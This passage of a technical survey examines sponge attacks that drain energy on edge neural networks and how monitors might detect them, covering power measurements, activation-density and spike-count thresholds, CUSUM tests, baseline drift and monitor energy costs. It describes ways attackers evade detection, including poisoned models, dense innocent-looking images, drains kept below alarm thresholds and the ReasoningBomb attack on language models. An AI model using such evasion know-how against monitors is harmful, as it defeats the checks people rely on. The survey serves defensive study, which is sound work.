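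Spikes and energy use on the Akida chip had a correlation above 0.95, but this figure comes from only four versions of one network. One version had 8 per cent more activity than the baseline and used 6.6 per cent more energy, while another had 2 per cent more activity and used 3.3 per cent more energy. A spike count can reveal a large change in energy use, but the owner would have to calibrate it on the actual chip before using it to estimate a small one.

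### Conflicting readings from two phones

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure a persistent attack on real phones. They trained two small image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, to produce more non-zero activations than normal. They then ran the clean and poisoned versions continuously on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor and one with the older Snapdragon 845. The phones were in flight mode with the screen as dark as possible.

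Google has restricted access to several low-level Android functions since 2018, so Wang and colleagues could not measure the processor's energy directly. They used the battery percentages from Battery Historian and, separately, the voltage and current from the fuel gauge, which their app read after every 100 images. The table shows both sets of measurements, and its last column gives the change in energy, calculated as mean power times run time. The power and time figures exclude the first ten rounds, before the phones had reached a steady state.

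| Processor | Network | Battery used, clean → poisoned | Mean power (W) | Run time (s) | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV2 | 16% → 20% | 6.99 → 6.89 | 1,620 → 1,626 | −1.0% |
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3, strongest attack | 16% → 21% | 6.32 → 7.08 | 2,229 → 2,033 | +2.1% |
| 845 | MobileNetV2 | 14% → 16% | 3.39 → 3.28 | 1,157 → 1,208 | +0.9% |
| 845 | MobileNetV3, strongest attack | 16% → 18% | 3.40 → 3.45 | 1,442 → 1,416 | −0.4% |

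The two methods give very different results. For MobileNetV2 on the newer phone, the poisoned model appears to have used 25 per cent more energy according to the battery percentage, but slightly less according to the fuel gauge readings. For MobileNetV3 on the same phone, mean power rose by 12 per cent, but the run finished 9 per cent sooner, so total energy use rose by only about 2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack works on the newer processor and that the evidence for the older one is unclear. Their case for the newer processor depends largely on Battery Historian. Heat adds further uncertainty because it can slow the processor more in one run than in another. The increases of 14 to 21 per cent on Snapdragon phones mentioned earlier probably come from this study. If so, they are weaker evidence than they seem. Alternating clean and poisoned runs and measuring them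 with an external power meter would give a much clearer answer.

An ordinary app has even less information about its energy use. Android divides the energy of a shared component among programs according to how long each one used it. If the processor uses 100 milliamp-hours in 20 minutes and an app uses it for 10 of those minutes, Android assigns the app 50 milliamp-hours. Android therefore assigns too little energy to an app whose calculations draw more power than those of other apps, as they would under an attack on zero-skipping.

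### Detecting attacks from energy use

Researchers have had more success using energy to detect other attacks on Internet-of-Things devices, such as network-connected cameras, sensors and appliances. In *Detection of Network Scanning in the Internet of Things* (2025), Ottali, Perazzo and Vecchio powered a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, through an external meter that took 4,000 samples a second. They recorded its energy use during five ordinary tasks, such as installing updates and streaming video, and in a sixth test while a laptop scanned it for open network ports, as an intruder might before breaking in. They divided the recordings into one-second windows and described each by seven statistics, including the mean, maximum and standard deviation. A neural network recognised 1,803 of the 1,856 windows that contained a scan, or 97.14 per cent.

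The scan tended to use less energy than the ordinary tasks, and to use it more evenly, so an alarm for high consumption would probably have missed it. The classifier had instead learned a pattern of energy use. It misclassified 54 of the 9,122 ordinary windows as a scan. At that rate of 0.6 per cent, a device that checks itself every second would produce about 500 false alarms a day.

Ottali and colleagues review earlier studies of malware detection on medical devices and industrial computers, with accuracies of 85 to 99 per cent, and of attacks on smart cameras, speakers and lights. Other researchers had already detected malware on phones by its energy use. Dipta and Gulmezoglu detected 15 variants of attacks that exploit a processor's internal design, mostly to steal data. Their detector reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

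Such a detector can sometimes work without a laptop or an external meter. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) describes one that learns and runs entirely on a low-cost microcontroller. A Z-score is a reading's distance from its normal average, divided by the normal standard deviation. The microcontroller combines five Z-scores, calculated from its current readings, into one measure of how unusual the device's behaviour is.

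Paul and Zuzak report the most impressive result for neural networks. Their detector records the power trace of the network's last layer and correlates it with a stored trace for the predicted class. In tests of 318,400 clean and attacked inputs on two microcontrollers, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. However, all the attacks aimed to cause wrong answers rather than drain energy.

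There are good reasons to doubt that this detector would catch a sponge attack. It filters out the constant part of the trace, which contains the average power. Correlation depends only on the trace's shape, so an attack that multiplied the whole trace by a constant would not change the result. A sponge attack can also add most of its work in the earlier layers, which the detector does not record. The same sensor could measure total energy, but that would be a different detector with an unknown detection rate.

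Meyers used the FPGA sensors to detect inputs unlike those in the training data. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of normal handwritten digits, the sensors rejected all images of random noise and 69 per cent of pictures of clothing, but only 33 per cent of distorted digits. At one inference a second, the same threshold would reject about 4,300 normal inputs a day.

A second detector combined evidence from multiple inferences to detect altered weights. On a small digit classifier, it needed 43 inferences to reliably detect random changes to 1 per cent of the weights, and three for changes to 10 per cent. This is promising against persistent attacks, but an attacker trying to waste energy would choose the changes more carefully. The thesis presents a sponge attack on FPGA accelerators but does not test the detectors against it.

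None of these detection experiments included a sponge attack. Their high detection rates show that energy traces contain useful information about what a device is doing, but they do not predict how often a monitor would detect a sponge attack, during which the device keeps doing its normal task on inputs that may look normal. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) did poison models for sensing devices, but it proposes removing parts of the model instead of monitoring its energy.

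### When a monitor uses more energy than it saves

A monitor also draws on the battery, and it does so every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Let M be the energy it uses per day, including any energy wasted on false alarms. Let q be the share of time the device is under attack, and d the share of the attack's extra energy that the device avoids because of the monitor. A full day under attack adds sE(r − 1), so the monitor saves energy on average only if

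M < q × d × sE(r − 1).

If attacks are present 1 per cent of the time, even a perfect monitor may use at most 0.8 per cent of the device's normal energy in the severe case from the first table (s = 0.5, r = 2.6). In the mild case (s = 0.1, r = 1.09), the limit is 0.009 per cent, or nine microwatts on a device that draws a tenth of a watt on average.

Published monitors use far more than this when they run continuously. Meyers reports 0.929 watts for the neural network accelerator, 0.275 watts for the voltage sensors and 0.014 watts for the circuit that evaluates them. The sensors and circuit take up about 1 per cent of the chip's logic but add 31 per cent to the accelerator's power. If the accelerator were the only other thing using the battery, a perfect monitor would save energy against an attack that multiplies energy use by 2.6 only if the attack were present at least 19 per cent of the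 time. It would never save energy against an attack that multiplies energy use by 1.24, because the monitor uses more energy than the attack adds.

The microcontroller detector uses a lot of energy for a different reason. An inference takes 0.96 milliseconds, and the check adds 1.64 milliseconds on the same processor. If the processor draws the same power throughout, checking every inference multiplies the energy per inference by 2.7, slightly more than the strongest attack on the spiking networks does. A second processor could do the check instead, but it would also need power, and Paul and Zuzak estimate that sending it the 10,000 bytes of one trace and analysing them would take 13 to 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

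*Empowering IoT Security* (2026) measured a system that inspects network traffic on an ESP32, a common microcontroller with a built-in radio. The device drew 0.355 watts in normal operation, 0.630 watts while a simple filter examined the traffic, and 0.930 watts when the filter triggered a larger model. This design saves energy as long as suspicious traffic is rare. If an attacker could send enough of it to keep the larger model running, the defence itself would drain the battery by raising the device's power draw to 2.6 times its normal level.

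Measuring less often reduces the energy the monitor itself uses. A battery drain has to continue for hours or days to do much harm, so a monitor can usually miss most inferences and still detect an attack in time. The universal mask on the gesture network adds about 3 joules an hour, so detecting it an hour late would waste only that much. If the FPGA sensors could switch off completely and ran only 1 per cent of the time, their average energy use would fall from 31 to 0.3 per cent of the accelerator's. If attacks multiply energy use by 2.6, a perfect monitor would then save energy overall as long as they were present more than about 0.2 per cent of the time. The measurements should come at unpredictable times, so that an attacker cannot pause during each one.

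Monitoring signals that the device already produces uses even less energy. A phone needs its fuel gauge anyway, and a chip that skips zeros already detects them, so the monitor only has to count them. The break-even condition also considers only energy. If reaching a dead sensor takes a day's walk up a mountain, its owner may accept a slightly shorter battery life in exchange for a warning.

### Putting the monitor outside the main processor

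A monitor that runs as software on the main processor needs no extra hardware, but an attacker who takes over that processor can switch it off or change its readings. In *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity*, Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues (2026) describe a design that avoids this problem for attacks that make a program execute the wrong instructions. A physically separate monitor receives a record of the instructions and compares it with a stored model of normal behaviour. The main processor cannot access the monitor, so malicious software cannot inspect or alter it. Another separate component can briefly delay the processor's output and block it if the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers have built parts of the system but have not yet fully combined them.

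An energy monitor could use the same separation. A second, very small microcontroller would read a current sensor on the main processor's supply line and store the normal range in its own memory. Malicious software on the main processor could still change its power draw but could not falsify the sensor's readings.

This protection matters most against a compromised sensor driver or other malicious software with extensive rights. Shining a light into the camera or supplying a poisoned model does not give an attacker control of the software, so activity counts on the main processor would still be correct. Against these attacks, a separate monitor may add cost but little security.

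Separating the monitor from the main processor also creates practical problems. An external monitor measures only current, so it needs a way to determine when an inference begins and ends. Paul and Zuzak used a trigger signal in their experiments to mark the relevant part of the trace. If the main processor sends that signal, compromised software can send it at the wrong time. They suggest that the monitor could instead search the trace for the inference's typical pattern, but this takes additional computation. The alarm also needs its own route, because a monitor that reports through the main processor's radio depends on the processor it is supposed to check. Someone who can open the case can also bypass the current sensor with a piece of wire.

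Benda and colleagues propose stacking a security chip directly on top of the main one, where it would have its own connections to the sensors. This would solve part of the wiring problem. Their experiment collected readings from an ordinary graphics card through standard software. They did not test a stacked chip or measure how much energy it would use.

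## Detecting unusual activity inside the network

A sponge attack on a network that skips zeros, communicates by spikes or exits early has to increase activity inside the network, and a device can count that activity directly. To detect an attack from this count, the device also needs a baseline for normal activity, which is hard to set because harmless inputs differ widely in how much activity they cause.

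### From a count to an alarm

The designer starts by choosing a statistic that rises with energy use. On a chip that skips zeros, this could be the activation density of each layer. In a spiking network, it could be the number of spikes each layer emits per time bin of, say, ten milliseconds. In a multi-exit network, it could be the exit where computation stopped.

The designer then runs the network on clean inputs, preferably from the device's own sensor, and records the statistic for each one. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, determines the threshold. With 10,000 clean inputs and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the value that 100 of them exceed. In use, the device flags every input whose statistic is above the threshold.

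*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a hardware detector for unusual activity in image classifiers. It takes eight readings per inference: the mean and spread of the input values, the average activation and the share of zeros after the first layer, the largest activation in a later layer, and three measures of the network's confidence. Each reading has a lower and an upper limit, and the detector flags the inference if any reading falls outside its limits. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, the designer allots an eighth of that rate to each reading, split equally between its two limits. With 5,000 clean inferences for a class, only about three lie beyond any one limit, so each limit depends on a few unusual images.

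The readings need little hardware. A circuit measures the share of zeros in a layer's output by adding one to a counter whenever a zero passes, without storing the output. The final comparison takes two clock cycles.

### Separate baselines for layers, classes and time bins

A single total for the whole network can hide a change in one part of it. Suppose a detector takes eight independent readings, and an attack raises one of them by four standard deviations. The average of the eight rises by only 1.4 of its own standard deviations, well within the normal range. TERMon's separate limits would catch this reading because, for normally distributed values, each limit is about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean.

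The total works better against an attack that raises every reading slightly. If all eight readings rise by one standard deviation, none reaches its limit, but the total rises by 2.8 of its own standard deviations. Real layers influence one another, so the gain would be smaller. A detector for sponge attacks could set limits on both the individual readings and the total, with each layer's reading weighted in the total by how many multiplications its outputs cause.

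Sateesan and Dushku also set a separate limit for each predicted class. Suppose photographs that a network labels as ships have an average density of 0.63 and those it labels as cats 0.56, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attack that raises a cat photograph to 0.63 gives it the density of an average ship, so a single threshold for all images would have to be set too high to catch it. A 1 per cent threshold for cats alone would be 0.607, which would catch it. An attacker could instead use images that the network labels as ships, but the attack would then fail to preserve the answer "cat".

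Measuring activity in time bins reveals changes that do not affect the total. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in spiking networks. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network and later activates with a trigger. The triggers in this study shift input events in time without changing their number. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a detector based on event counts caught about 1 per cent of the triggered inputs, no better than chance. A detector that measured timing caught all examples of two trigger types and 93 to 94 per cent of a third. Its designers chose its features to suit these triggers, and warn that the result does not show robustness to an attacker who preserves the timing statistics.

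Time bins may add less against the known sponge attacks on spiking networks. In the example recordings in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, both the per-input attack and the universal mask raised activity throughout the recording, so total activity would also have risen.

### Why flat images produce more activity

Müller and Quiring provide the best evidence on how well activation density could separate attacks from ordinary images. They worked out why images with large areas of even colour produce so few zero activations.

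A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Most kernels respond to a pattern such as an edge. A simple edge kernel multiplies three neighbouring pixels by −1, 0 and 1 and adds the results, so three equal pixels give zero. Nearly all of this kernel's outputs are close to zero on a flat image, while a textured image produces a wide range of positive and negative outputs.

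Batch normalisation then applies a fixed formula to each output x:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are a mean and variance recorded during training, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For positive γ, the value survives ReLU if x is greater than

θ = μ − β√(σ² + ε)/γ,

which Müller and Quiring call the zero threshold.

Suppose μ is 0, σ and γ are 1, and β is 0.2, so θ is −0.2. A flat image whose outputs are between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps all of them, while a textured image whose outputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 keeps only 58 per cent. If β were −0.2 instead, the flat image would produce only zeros. Müller and Quiring calculated θ for the first ten of these steps in several common networks and found that it was negative more often than positive, so on balance flat images lose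 fewer values to ReLU than textured ones do. Images of random noise, which have no flat areas, had a density of only 0.495 on ResNet-18, well below that of ordinary photographs.

An attacker cannot raise the density of non-zero activations much by changing the input image. The increase occurs mainly in the first few layers, because the input has less influence on deeper ones. Different kernels also respond to different patterns, so it is hard to find an image that makes all of them produce non-zero values.

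### How attack images compare with ordinary ones

Müller and Quiring measured density on seven image classifiers. They used 50,000 ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, images made by each of the two attack methods in *Sponge Examples*, and near-uniform images whose pixel values vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. They also picked out the 100 ordinary photographs with the highest density, the top 0.2 per cent. The table gives the average density for each group.

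| Network | Ordinary photographs | Genetic attack | Gradient-based attack | 100 densest photographs | Near-uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
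| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

On ResNet-18, the densest harmless photographs have higher densities than the images from either older attack, so a threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also flag some harmless photographs. Müller and Quiring name underwater scenes and photographs with sky backgrounds as typical flat images. The overlap depends on the network. On the three DenseNets, both older attacks produced higher densities than the densest photographs, so a threshold could separate them better.

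If the densities of ordinary photographs on ResNet-18 follow a normal distribution, their mean of 0.592 and the mean of 0.680 among the highest 0.2 per cent imply a standard deviation of about 0.028. A threshold of 0.66 would then catch nearly all the attack images in the table and falsely flag about 0.7 per cent of ordinary photographs. That would be a respectable result for a detector used on a broad mixture of pictures.

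A fixed camera records a narrow range of scenes, and images from one pointed at a reef or the sky may exceed the threshold for hours. Its owner can record a new baseline on site, but if the local scenes have an average density of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the 1 per cent threshold rises to 0.697. The monitor would then miss every attack image on ResNet-18 except the near-uniform ones. Müller and Quiring also found that a network can adapt to such scenes. Training ResNet-18 further on 2,510 flat photographs raised its activation sparsity on flat images by an average of 4.5 per cent.

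An attacker can also submit the dense photographs themselves. Müller and Quiring propose this as an attack because the images look inconspicuous and are quick to find. The attacker does not need access to the target network, because the denser of two photographs on one network is usually also the denser on another (in about 82 per cent of pairs, judging by the rank correlation they report). The detector can identify images that take a lot of energy to process, but no limit on density can distinguish a picture of the sky submitted as an attack from one submitted innocently.

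In an independent check, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured the lowest and highest density among clean test images for two networks and two image collections. The attack columns give averages.

| Network and images | Clean images, lowest to highest | Genetic attack | Near-uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.537–0.641 | 0.624 | 0.643 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.532–0.656 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
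| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.617–0.679 | 0.657 | 0.640 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.595–0.655 | 0.645 | 0.656 |

The genetic attack's images stayed within the density range of clean images in all four tests. The near-uniform images were denser than the densest clean image in three tests, though only slightly in two of them. In the fourth, they were less dense than the average clean image and took less energy to process, so a detector would not need to catch them.

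The narrow range that makes these attacks hard to detect also limits their damage. In Müller and Quiring's tests, near-uniform images on ResNet-18 produced the largest increase in average density, a factor of 1.2. The effect on energy is smaller still, at 2 to 3 per cent in simulations by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues.

The survey by Gu and colleagues cites Müller and Quiring's paper as the representative work on sparsity monitoring and lists it among defences with direct evidence, but Müller and Quiring did not build or test a monitor. Their paper supports the idea that density rises under attack. It reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and its densest photographs give reason to expect that a monitor would do poorly on both.

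### Spikes and exits

Attacks on spiking networks cause larger increases in activity, so they should be easier to detect. How much easier depends on how widely activity varies between normal recordings, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos do not report. The table shows what a threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would detect for two assumed levels of variation. Both calculations assume that activity is normally distributed and that the attack multiplies every recording's activity by the same factor.

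| Increase in synaptic operations | Detected if clean recordings vary by 5% | Detected if clean recordings vary by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| ×1.09 (universal mask, gestures) | 31% | 6% |
| ×1.24 (universal mask, spoken digits) | 98% | 28% |
| ×1.50 (per-input attack, written digits) | nearly 100% | 75% |
| ×2.60 (per-input attack, gestures) | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

Real attacks may be harder to detect than this. In the gesture network, the attack multiplied the energy used per recording by 2.60 on average, but multiplied total energy by only 2.47. It must therefore have raised energy by a larger factor for quiet recordings than for busy ones, and a quiet recording can gain a lot of activity before it looks busier than a normal busy one. A separate baseline for each gesture would reduce this problem if some gestures normally involve more movement than others.

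The chip also has to count the spikes. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) discusses a detector that counts spikes in groups of neurons and passes the counts to a classifier, a method that other researchers proposed for finding hardware faults. The paper notes that spiking network chips typically lack the circuits to record internal spikes. An attacker who has altered the chip itself could also change a neuron's output before it reaches the counter.

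The exit an image uses is easy to record, but a late exit is weak evidence of an attack because difficult images normally exit late. In the edge-and-cloud test of DeepSloth, the attack sent 96 per cent of images in the easier collection to the cloud, raising the average response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. In the harder collection, it sent 99.97 per cent to the cloud and raised the average from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. If images that stay on the device take almost no time, about 5 per cent of ordinary images in the easier collection and two-thirds in the harder one already went to the cloud. An alarm for every image sent to the cloud would therefore be useless on the harder collection, although the share of late exits over many images would still reveal the attack on the easier one.

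### Why most alarms would be false

Sateesan and Dushku describe a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent as a strict setting. At one inference a second, a device runs 86,400 inferences a day, so this setting would produce 864 false alarms on a day without any attack.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of inferences under attack, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

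πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 90 per cent of attacked inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Inferences under attack | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,776 | 778 | 91% |
| 1% | 778 | 855 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 78 | 863 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 864 | 0.9% |

If 0.1 per cent of inferences were under attack, catching every attacked input would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8 to 9 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect, but a very low rate is hard to verify. To limit false alarms to one a week, the detector can wrongly flag only about one inference in 600,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the detector meets this target, the owner would need about 1.8 million independent clean inferences without an alarm, which would take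 three weeks of continuous recording.

Successive camera frames are correlated, so the alarms would cluster. Fog could cause thousands of false alarms in one morning, followed by a week with very few. A battery-draining attack has to be sustained to do much harm, so averages over many inferences are more useful than single readings.

False alarms can also use energy. Suppose the device runs one extra inference after each false alarm, while the detector catches every attacked input and saves all the extra energy it would have used. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the detector would save energy overall against near-uniform images, which add about 3 per cent to the energy, only if at least about a quarter of all inferences were under attack. That threshold falls to 4 per cent for an attack that multiplies energy use by 1.24, and to 0.6 per cent for one that multiplies it by 2.6. An alarm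 on single inputs is therefore hard to justify by the energy it saves for image classifiers on zero-skipping chips, though it could save more in spiking networks.

### What detectors have caught so far

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of an activity-based detector on sponge attacks against image classifiers or spiking networks. Raptis and Stratigopoulos leave defences, including monitoring the distribution of inputs, to future work.

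The closest tests used attacks that were not designed to drain energy. Sateesan and Dushku ran their detector on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. By combining flags from several inferences, it reliably detected weight changes that reduced accuracy. It flagged harmless weight changes about as rarely as it flagged a clean model. This is sensible for a device that is expensive to repair, but the detector could also miss a model altered to waste energy without losing accuracy. It mostly failed to detect single inputs that were unfamiliar or designed to cause errors. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector.

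Researchers have also tested detectors against attacks that increase computation in trackers and language models. TrackShield includes an anomaly score based on the tracker's internal counts. Its designers tested it on SlowTrack, but not on a version adapted to evade it. For language models, Gu and colleagues cite ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes a model produce very long chains of reasoning. Its evasion rate was 99.8 per cent against a detector that checked the input, 98.7 per cent against one that checked the output, and 98.4 per cent against one that checked both. Those detectors did not measure activity inside the network, so the results provide little evidence about how well detectors based on density or spike counts would work.

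## Small steady drains and attackers who stay below the alarm

A drain of a few per cent is smaller than the normal variation in energy use between inferences, so a monitor cannot detect it from a single reading. Over many inferences, the normal variation largely cancels out while the drain adds up, so the monitor needs a test that accumulates evidence across readings.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* estimates that its gesture network uses 8.98 millijoules per inference. The universal mask adds 0.808. Assume that the readings are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, or 1.8 millijoules. The mask then raises the average by 0.45 standard deviations. An alarm set three standard deviations above the clean mean, at 14.4 millijoules, would go off for about 0.5 per cent of attacked inferences and 0.14 per cent of clean ones. At one inference a second,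 that is about 465 alarms on a day under attack and 117 on a day without one. The daily total would therefore clearly reveal the attack, even though a single alarm is weak evidence of one.

### Moving averages and cumulative sums

A moving average is the mean of the most recent w readings. If the readings are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the mean has a standard deviation of σ/√w, called its standard error. For 100 inferences the standard error is 0.18 millijoules, so the mask shifts the mean by 4.5 standard errors. An alarm set at three standard errors would catch 93 per cent of groups of 100 in which every inference was attacked. It would also go off for 0.14 per cent of clean groups, or about once a day.

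The length of the window is a compromise. Fifty inferences into an attack, half of a 100-inference window is still clean readings, and the shift is only 2.25 standard errors. A shorter window would fill with attack readings sooner but have a larger standard error.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It converts each energy reading x into a Z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the clean mean, and keeps a running total:

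Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k), with C₀ = 0.

The alarm goes off when C reaches a threshold h. Without an attack, z averages zero, so subtracting k at every step pulls C back towards zero. If an attack raises the average of z above k, C climbs. The device needs to store only one number and do a few operations per inference.

The best value of k for detecting a shift of δ standard deviations is δ/2, according to lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), *Statistical Process Control*. This value follows from a more general form of the test, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. For each reading, the general test adds the logarithm of the ratio of the reading's probability density after the change to its density before. For normally distributed readings, this logarithm is δz − δ²/2, or δ(z − δ/2).

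The average run length is the mean number of inferences between false alarms when there is no attack. The detection delay is the number of inferences from the start of an attack to the alarm. Raising h increases both, but the run length grows far faster. For a long average run length A, Xie and colleagues give a threshold equivalent to h = ln(A)/δ and a delay of about

ln(A) / (δ²/2).

At one inference a second, one false alarm in 30 days means an A of 2.6 million and an h of 33. The test would then detect the mask after about 146 inferences, or two and a half minutes. Reducing false alarms to one a year would add only about 25 inferences to the delay. The table shows the same calculation for smaller drains, with k and h adjusted to each.

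| Energy added | Shift in standard deviations | Attacked inferences above the three-deviation limit | CUSUM delay | Energy lost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (universal mask) | 0.45 | 0.54% | 146 inferences (2.4 minutes) | 0.12 J |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.22% | 1,300 inferences (22 minutes) | 0.35 J |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.16% | 11,800 inferences (3.3 hours) | 1.1 J |

These delays are averages, and single runs can differ a lot. Xie and colleagues show a run in which the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations and CUSUM detects the change after 60 readings. That is much faster than the average delay for their threshold, which is about 250 readings by a standard approximation. With a threshold half as high, the same data produced a false alarm before the change happened.

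An alarm on single readings is still useful against large increases. A table on the user forum of JMP, a statistics program, compares such an alarm with CUSUM at the program's default settings. To detect a shift of half a standard deviation, the single-reading alarm takes 155 readings on average and CUSUM takes 38. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-reading alarm takes 2 and CUSUM takes 2.6. The per-input attack on the gesture network adds an average of 13.24 millijoules, more than seven standard deviations in this example, so a single-reading alarm would usually catch it at once. A device can easily run both tests.

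### When the baseline moves

All these delays assume independent readings, but successive readings from one sensor tend to be similar. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.9 and falls steadily as readings get further apart, 100 readings estimate the mean about as precisely as six independent ones. The mask then shifts the mean by 1.1 standard errors instead of 4.5. An alarm that ignored the correlation would go off for 23 per cent of clean groups. Averaging about 1,900 readings would restore the original precision, so this kind of correlation slows the test but does not prevent detection.

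Drift is a harder problem because the mean itself moves. A street has more traffic at rush hour and more pedestrians in summer. Chips leak more current when they are warm, batteries age over months, and a software update can change the energy per inference overnight. Suppose these influences move the mean with a standard deviation of σ_d, and an attack adds energy a to each inference. Over n inferences, the attack shifts the average by

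a / √(σ_d² + σ²/n)

standard deviations. A larger n shrinks only the second term under the root. If σ_d is 5 per cent of the clean energy, the mask never shifts the average by more than 1.8 standard deviations, however many inferences the device averages. An alarm at three would miss the mask in about 88 per cent of periods.

Drift of this size occurs in practice. Kim, Smith and Shin (2008), in *Detecting Energy-Greedy Anomalies and Mobile Malware Variants*, logged the power of an HP iPAQ handheld computer once a second while its battery ran down. Mean power was 84 to 86 milliwatts until the charge fell to 84 per cent, then 80 to 82 milliwatts until it reached 56 per cent. At 55 per cent, mean power jumped to 90 milliwatts and kept rising, although the workload had not changed. The jump from 80 to 90 milliwatts is a 12.5 per cent increase, more than the mask adds to the gesture network.

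Kim and colleagues stored separate reference patterns for high, medium and low battery charge. A camera could likewise have one baseline for day and another for night, although each would need its own clean data. Counting synaptic operations instead of measuring joules removes the influence of battery and temperature, but changes in the scene and the software still affect the count.

### Experience with phones

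Researchers had the same problem when they tried to detect malware on phones and handhelds from its power use. Kim and colleagues' detector for the iPAQ compared measured power with a stored average for the device's current state, such as screen on or off. If power was repeatedly more than 20 per cent above that average, the detector recorded a power trace, smoothed it with a moving average and compared it with known patterns. With a lower threshold, brief power spikes caused false alarms even when no application was running.

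In a test of 270 patterns, the detector recognised 99 per cent of the malware. The malicious programs included imitations of four phone worms and a program that kept the Wi-Fi radio at full power while the screen showed it as off. These were large drains, since switching on Wi-Fi multiplied the handheld's energy use by 2.5. A steady increase of 9 per cent would not have triggered the detector. The experiment also assumed that only one application ran at a time.

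Liu, Yan and colleagues (2009), in *VirusMeter*, tried to account for normal use. Their program ran on a Nokia 5500 phone and predicted battery consumption from measurements such as call length, message size and signal strength. It raised an alarm if consumption was too far above the prediction. The phone reported its charge only in steps of about 14 per cent, so the program compared actual and predicted consumption over one step, seven steps (a full battery) or 28 steps (four full batteries). The table shows how often it detected spyware that listened in on calls, and how often it raised a false alarm on clean data.

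| Prediction method | Result | 1 step | 7 steps | 28 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | spyware detected | 66.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Linear regression | false alarms | 22.4% | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Neural network | spyware detected | 82.9% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Neural network | false alarms | 10.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

Accumulating evidence helped, but far less than it would have if the errors had been independent. Averaging 28 independent errors makes them about five times smaller, which should nearly eliminate false alarms if the alarm threshold stays the same. With linear regression, the false alarm rate only halved. For another kind of spyware, the same method detected fewer cases over 28 steps than over seven. Liu and colleagues suspect that errors built up because the real relationship between use and consumption is not linear, and longer averaging cannot correct a prediction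 that is always wrong in the same direction.

In 2013, Hoffmann, Neumann and Holz tested the idea on Android phones with both artificial and real malware. They found that normal consumption varied widely and that the malware added too little to stand out from the measuring tools' average error. They argued that the earlier results did not apply to modern smartphones. *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring* (2017) attributes the failure to unpredictable influences such as user behaviour and signal strength.

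Later successes mostly involved software with a more distinctive effect on power. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* (2018) cites a study in which Azmoodeh and colleagues detected ransomware on Android devices from power consumption alone. The PC detector by Dipta and Gulmezoglu also relied on each attack's characteristic pattern. *Measuring and estimating power consumption in Android to support energy-based intrusion detection* addressed a weakness of the 2008 experiment by testing a flood of network requests while a legitimate app was running. None of these studies answers Hoffmann and colleagues' objection as it applies to small, steady drains on a phone. A fixed sensor that runs the same neural network once a second has no user and fewer programs, so its baseline should be much easier to predict.

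### When the attack is part of the baseline

Suppose an installer records a camera's baseline energy use on site while the universal mask is already active. The baseline mean is then 9.79 millijoules instead of 8.98, and the drain never registers as a change. If the mask later disappears, energy use falls by 0.45 standard deviations. A second CUSUM for decreases would detect that, so the owner might learn of the attack when it ends. Kim and colleagues warn that malicious activity in the recorded profile leads to missed attacks. VirusMeter also has to be trained on a clean device, which the buyer of a poisoned network may never have had.

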